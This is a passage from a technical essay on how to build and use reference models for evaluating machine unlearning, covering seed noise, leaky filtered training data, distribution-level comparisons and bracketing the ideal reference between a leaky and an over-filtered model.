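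Small models are the natural substitute, but the same tests are too hard for them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tried medical exam questions on models below 1.8 billion parameters and found that even the unfiltered ones were too weak for the scores to be meaningful. Shilov and colleagues had the same problem with hazardous-knowledge questions and used loss instead. A loss curve can't be converted into a percentage-point correction on a multiple-choice test, because a model's loss can improve for a long time before its answers do. Small models can still show the curve's shape. If the curves at three or four small sizes bend in the same way, it's reasonable to assume a similar bend for the large model and to use one or two large reference models to set the curve's height.

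Varying only the last stage of training would also reduce the compute needed. O'Brien and colleagues train in two stages, of 500 billion and 50 billion tokens. If four references started from a shared model that had finished the first stage, they would take 700 billion tokens in total instead of 2,200 billion. The references would also share their starting weights and most of their training, which removes some of the random variation between them.

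But the first stage has to be clean. Any text its filter missed is in the training data of all four models, so the curve starts partway up, as it does with a filter that misses 2%. The slope also may not apply to all of training, because a model probably retains the last text it was trained on better than text from 400 billion tokens earlier. A curve from the final stage would then exaggerate the effect of the same amount of text spread throughout training. The two main filtered biology models already differ only in this stage, and their scores are too close together to reveal a slope.

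For knowledge that a model learns in fine-tuning, the whole ablation takes little compute. With *TOFU*, an evaluator could put back one, two or five of the 20 omitted authors and get a complete curve from a few short runs. The curve should be close to a straight line because the authors are fairly separate, apart from what the model learns from their shared template. *TOFU* would also be a good place to check the method, since the evaluator can compare the estimate with the clean reference.

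Removable modules might eventually reduce the compute needed to make references for pretraining as well. Roland and colleagues report that one model with a module for each dangerous subject can approximate several models that each had a different subject filtered out. One run could then replace several, though the references would differ in subject and not in the size of the leak. Anthropic also cautions that the evaluations measured next-token prediction and not performance on real tasks. A model with a module switched off would therefore need checking against at least one properly filtered model before anyone used it as a reference.

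## What does comparing against several reference models add?

An evaluator learns different things from a second reference model depending on how it differs from the first. If the models differ only in random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, the difference between their scores is noise. If they were trained on differently filtered data, the difference also reflects what each filter missed or wrongly removed. An evaluator needs both comparisons, because adding models trained on the same data doesn't correct for a leak in that data.

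### How far retrained models differ by chance

*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* retrained an image classifier three times for each test on CIFAR-10. When the forget set was 1% of the training images, the retrained models labelled 94.22% of the forgotten images correctly, with a standard deviation of 1.24 points. The original models got 100%.

A spread of 1.24 points is large when the whole drop is only 5.78. If an unlearning method brings the score down to 97%, it has achieved 52% of the drop measured against the average reference, but 43% against a reference one standard deviation lower and 66% against one that much higher. Three of the paper's methods scored between 94.67% and 95.33% on the forgotten images, all within one standard deviation of the average reference.

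Most of this spread probably doesn't come from training. The forget set held only about 450 images, and the paper used a seed to split the data as well, so each run may have forgotten different ones. Drawing 450 images at random gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.942 \times 0.058}{450}} \approx 0.011$$

or 1.1 points, which is nearly all of the spread. On the fixed set of 10,000 test images, the same retrained models differed by only 0.02 points. With half of the data forgotten, sampling would account for about 0.2 points, but the observed spread was 0.52, so there the training runs themselves seem to matter more.

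If an unlearned model and its reference answer the same questions, much of the sampling error cancels in the gap between their scores. It's therefore better to compute this gap for each run and report how much it varies than to report the spread of the reference's scores.

### Why averaging doesn't remove a leak

Write the score of the $i$-th reference as

$$R_i = R^* + b + e_i$$

where $R^*$ is the ideal reference's score, $b$ is the error from the training data, and $e_i$ is the chance error of that run. Averaging $n$ models divides the standard deviation of the chance error by $\sqrt{n}$ but leaves $b$ as it was. If $b$ is 5 points and the runs vary by 1.24, then 100 references would pin down their average to within about a quarter of a point, and that average would still be 5 points too high. The evaluator would only become more confident in the wrong pass mark.

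Agreement between reference models trained with different seeds isn't evidence that they are clean either. Cho and colleagues published the log probabilities that three *TOFU* reference models assigned to possible professions for an omitted author's father. The models gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" a probability of about 15%, 41% and 18%. Their probabilities for "a professional videographer" varied far more, at 30%, 6% and 0.2%. The shared tendency towards the dermatologist answer presumably comes from the retained authors or from pretraining. If the father really had been a dermatologist, an evaluator couldn't have told from the agreement between the three models whether they had guessed his profession or learned it from training data.

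### Comparing whole distributions

For small image classifiers, researchers have compared whole distributions of models, as the formal definition of unlearning requires. The largest example is the first NeurIPS unlearning competition, held in 2023. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) report in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* that 1,121 teams competed to make an age-estimation classifier forget some of the people whose photographs it was trained on. The organisers ran each submission 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models.

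They did this separately for every forgotten photograph. Each model has some degree of confidence in the correct age group, which gives one histogram for the unlearned models and one for the retrained ones. The organisers then tried many simple rules for telling the two apart, such as calling a model unlearned if its confidence is above some cut-off. Let FPR be how often a rule mistakes an unlearned model for a retrained one, and FNR how often it makes the opposite mistake. The estimated distance is

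$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}$$

where $\delta$ is a small fixed allowance. If a rule is wrong 20% of the time in each direction, $\hat\varepsilon$ is about $\log 4$, or 1.39, which means that some outcome is about four times as likely under one procedure as under the other. The organisers kept the most successful rule for each photograph and awarded points that halved with every 0.5 increase in $\hat\varepsilon$. They averaged the points over the forget set, then adjusted the result for any loss of accuracy on other photographs.

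Some of the rules used two cut-offs to catch methods whose models have the right average confidence but vary too little or too much, which a comparison of averages would miss. Triantafillou and colleagues found that several methods with similar average accuracy on the forgotten photographs got very different scores for forgetting.

This takes a lot of training. The later report used 1,024 models of each kind and repeated the evaluation 20 times, which in the strictest version requires 20,480 original models and as many retrained ones. Reusing one set of 1,024 retrained models for all 20 repeats gave similar scores and the same ranking. The version that needs the least training, which the competition had used, starts every unlearning run from a single original model, and it underestimated one of the leading methods. That method adds no noise of its own, so an unlucky choice of original model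 may have affected all of its runs. An evaluator who trains many reference models but starts from one original model therefore still hasn't measured the noise from the choice of original.

Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning has no point if evaluating it takes more compute than retraining, unless the results of one evaluation hold for many later uses of the method. *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark for image classifiers, cites six of the competition's leading entries. But later evaluations use far fewer reference models than the competition did. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* uses four retrained models in its main privacy attack, and Cho and colleagues use three for their noise baseline.

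Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) used a different design in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*. They trained 256 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so each image was in the training data of about 128 models. They then had each classifier unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. For each image, they fitted one bell curve to the confidence of models that had unlearned it and another to the confidence of models never trained on it. To attack a new model, they checked which curve its confidence on the image fitted better.

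Before unlearning, this attack, which is tailored to each image, and an ordinary one that applies the same rule to every image both guessed correctly more than 78% of the time. The two best unlearning methods brought the ordinary attack below 55%, where 50% is chance. The tailored attack beat chance by two to three times as much, so these methods had removed less than the ordinary attack suggested. The methods ranked similarly under both attacks.

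Their results also show that evaluating a single model can be misleading. In one test, 100 models had unlearned the same image and differed only in the order of their training data. The attack's average confidence that the image had been in the training data was over 90%, but for ten of the models it wrongly indicated that the image had not been there. Anyone who evaluated only one of those ten would have concluded that the model had forgotten the image.

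Neither study tested leaky references. In the competition, all 512 retrained models used the same retain set. The organisers kept all photographs of a person together, either in the forget set or outside it, which prevents the most obvious kind of leak. If a leak had remained, it would have shifted the whole histogram of retrained models. A perfect method would then have looked different from the references, and training more models would only have made that difference more certain.

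Training reference models on random halves of the dataset, as Hayes and colleagues do, can help reveal leaked knowledge. Suppose the dataset contains a near-copy of a forgotten picture. About half of the models that weren't trained on the picture will have been trained on the near-copy, so the leak shows up as a difference between references. If the effect is large enough, the histogram may have two peaks. An evaluator who knows about the near-copy can sort the models by whether they trained on it and measure its effect. The attack could miss this because it fits a single bell curve, which Hayes and colleagues warn can fit two peaks badly.

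The researchers also tested PaLM 2, Google's language model, by fine-tuning 20 copies with 300 extra examples and 20 without them. All the copies started from the same pretrained model, so anything it had learned in pretraining was in every reference. That was harmless in this experiment because the researchers had written or randomly generated the examples themselves. With real knowledge, whatever the model had learned in pretraining would remain in all 20 references.

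### Bracketing the ideal reference

To deal with bias, an evaluator can use one reference that probably knows too much and another that probably knows too little. If the ideal reference lies between them, some verdicts hold wherever in that range it is. Let $R_L$ be the score of the leaky reference and $R_F$ the score of the over-filtered one. The assumption is

$$R_F \le R^* \le R_L$$

and it follows that

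$$U - R_L \le U - R^* \le U - R_F$$

where $U$ is the unlearned model's score. The amount of knowledge the method really left behind therefore lies between the two measured gaps.

As an invented example, let the over-filtered reference score 27 and the leaky one 35, and let the two-sided score tolerate a distance of up to 5 points from the ideal reference. The verdicts are:

| Unlearned model's score | One-sided verdict | Two-sided verdict |
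|---|---|---|
| Below 22 | Pass | Fail, forgot too much |
| 22 to 27 | Pass | Undecided |
| Above 27 and below 30 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 30 to 32 | Undecided | Pass |
| Above 32, up to 35 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Above 35, up to 40 | Fail | Undecided |
| Above 40 | Fail | Fail, forgot too little |

A method can pass the two-sided score only if the references are at most $2\tau$ apart, where $\tau$ is the tolerance, because the method has to score between $R_L - \tau$ and $R_F + \tau$. Here the references are 8 points apart and the tolerance is 5, so the passing range is 2 points wide.

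When the test is two-sided, failing against both references doesn't prove that a method would fail against the ideal reference. Suppose the tolerance is 3 points and the two references score 27 and 35. A method that scores 31 fails against both, but the ideal reference could also score 31, which would make the method exactly right. The failure is certain only if the method's score is above both references, or below both, by more than the tolerance.

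If both references rank two methods in the same order, the midpoint rule for two-sided scores implies that any ideal reference between them would too. The fraction forgotten, however, becomes a range. For example, if the original model scores 60 and the unlearned one 31, the method has achieved 116% of the drop to the leaky reference and 88% of the drop to the over-filtered one. A report should give both figures.

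In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, RMU failed the relearning test whichever of the two filtered models it was compared against.

Noise makes the bracket wider. If each end is the average of three models and single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each average has a standard error of about 0.87. Allowing two standard errors at each end stretches the range from 27–35 to about 25.3–36.7. The ends are more than 10 points apart, so no method can get a two-sided pass with a tolerance of 5. More seeds can only bring the range back towards 27–35, and narrowing it further requires better filters.

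Noise can also reverse the order of the reference models' scores. On the multiple-choice biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues' strong-filter model scored slightly higher than their weak-filter model, so labelling the ends of the range by filter strictness would have reversed them.

### When the ideal lies outside the bracket

The assumption that the ideal lies between the references is easy to get wrong, because a strict filter can leak too. A reference's score combines the effects of both faults:

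$$R = R^* + \ell - c$$

Here $\ell$ is how much the leaked target knowledge raises the score, and $c$ is how much the loss of harmless knowledge lowers it. A reference works as the lower end only if $c \ge \ell$.

Suppose the ideal reference would score 20. A weak filter misses forum posts that describe a procedure in everyday words, which adds 15 points. A stricter filter built from the same blocklist misses many of the same posts, which adds 9 points, but also removes some chemistry, which subtracts 2. The references score 35 and 27, as in the table, and both are too high. A method that scores 27 passes the one-sided test against both, even though it retains 7 points of target knowledge.

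An evaluator should therefore look for evidence that a strictly filtered model would score below the ideal model before using it as the lower end of the range. Poor results on neighbouring harmless subjects show that the filter removed too much, but not that this outweighs the leak. Testing isolated details of the target, which can't be worked out from background knowledge, measures the leak better. If the strict model gets many of these right, it shouldn't serve as the lower end. A range from chance to the original model's score would nearly always contain the ideal model's score, but it would be too wide to be much use, and narrowing it requires some claim about what the filters caught.

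Medical researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test without a perfect test to compare it with. One approach is a composite reference standard, which combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule, such as counting a patient as infected if either of two tests is positive. Another is latent class analysis, which treats the patient's true condition as unknown and estimates each test's error rate from how often the tests agree. In its basic form, latent class analysis assumes that the tests err independently among patients with the same true condition. Filters built from the same labels break this assumption. If two filters each miss 10% of the target documents independently, they both miss only 1%, but if they rely on the same vocabulary, they could both miss the same 10%. The analysis would count their agreement about those documents as evidence that the documents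 are harmless. O'Brien and colleagues' filters are an extreme case, because their classifier examines only the documents that the blocklist has caught, so deleting whatever either filter flags would remove no more than the blocklist does alone. To make these methods useful, an evaluator would need filters that fail for different reasons, such as one based on vocabulary and another based on expert labels of randomly chosen web pages.

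### Pairs of models with inserted text

Evaluators can avoid most of these assumptions by choosing a target that only one of two models has seen. *Hubble* (2025) provides such pairs of language models. In each pair, the standard model trains on ordinary text, and the perturbed model trains with inserted passages that represent private information, copyrighted text and leaked test questions. The eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training data (100 and 500 billion tokens), and text with or without the insertions.

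The suite is designed for studying memorisation, but its model pairs also suit unlearning evaluations. An evaluator can make the perturbed model unlearn the inserted passages and use the standard model of the same size and training length as the reference. If the passages appear nowhere else in the training data, the reference was not trained on them, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate what a filter missed. Test questions need an extra check, because ordinary web pages may also contain copies of a public test.

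The standard model lacks all three kinds of insertion, so it is over-filtered if the request covers only one of them. If the request is to remove only the private information, the right reference would have trained on the copyrighted text and the test questions. *Hubble* includes three 1-billion-parameter models, each with a single kind of insertion, to test whether the kinds interfere with one another. If they interfere little, the standard model is an acceptable substitute. But the main set has only one model for each combination, so it can't show how much a pair would differ by chance.

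These pairs are well suited to testing whether an unlearning method or a score works when the reference is right. An evaluator could also deliberately spoil the reference by training it further on some of the inserted passages, then measure how much the verdict changes.

Natural knowledge is much harder to isolate. Researchers know where they inserted a passage and how often it occurs, but nobody has such a record for the facts about a virus. *Hubble* addresses a small part of this problem with models trained on several paraphrases of the same biographies and test questions. But even a paraphrased biography has a known source, and leaving it out removes whatever the model learned from it. A method that passes on such pairs may be able to remove only isolated passages, and not a subject tied to the rest of biology. Clean pairs also can't be used to measure the leak in a reference trained on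 filtered web text, because that leak comes from documents nobody inserted.
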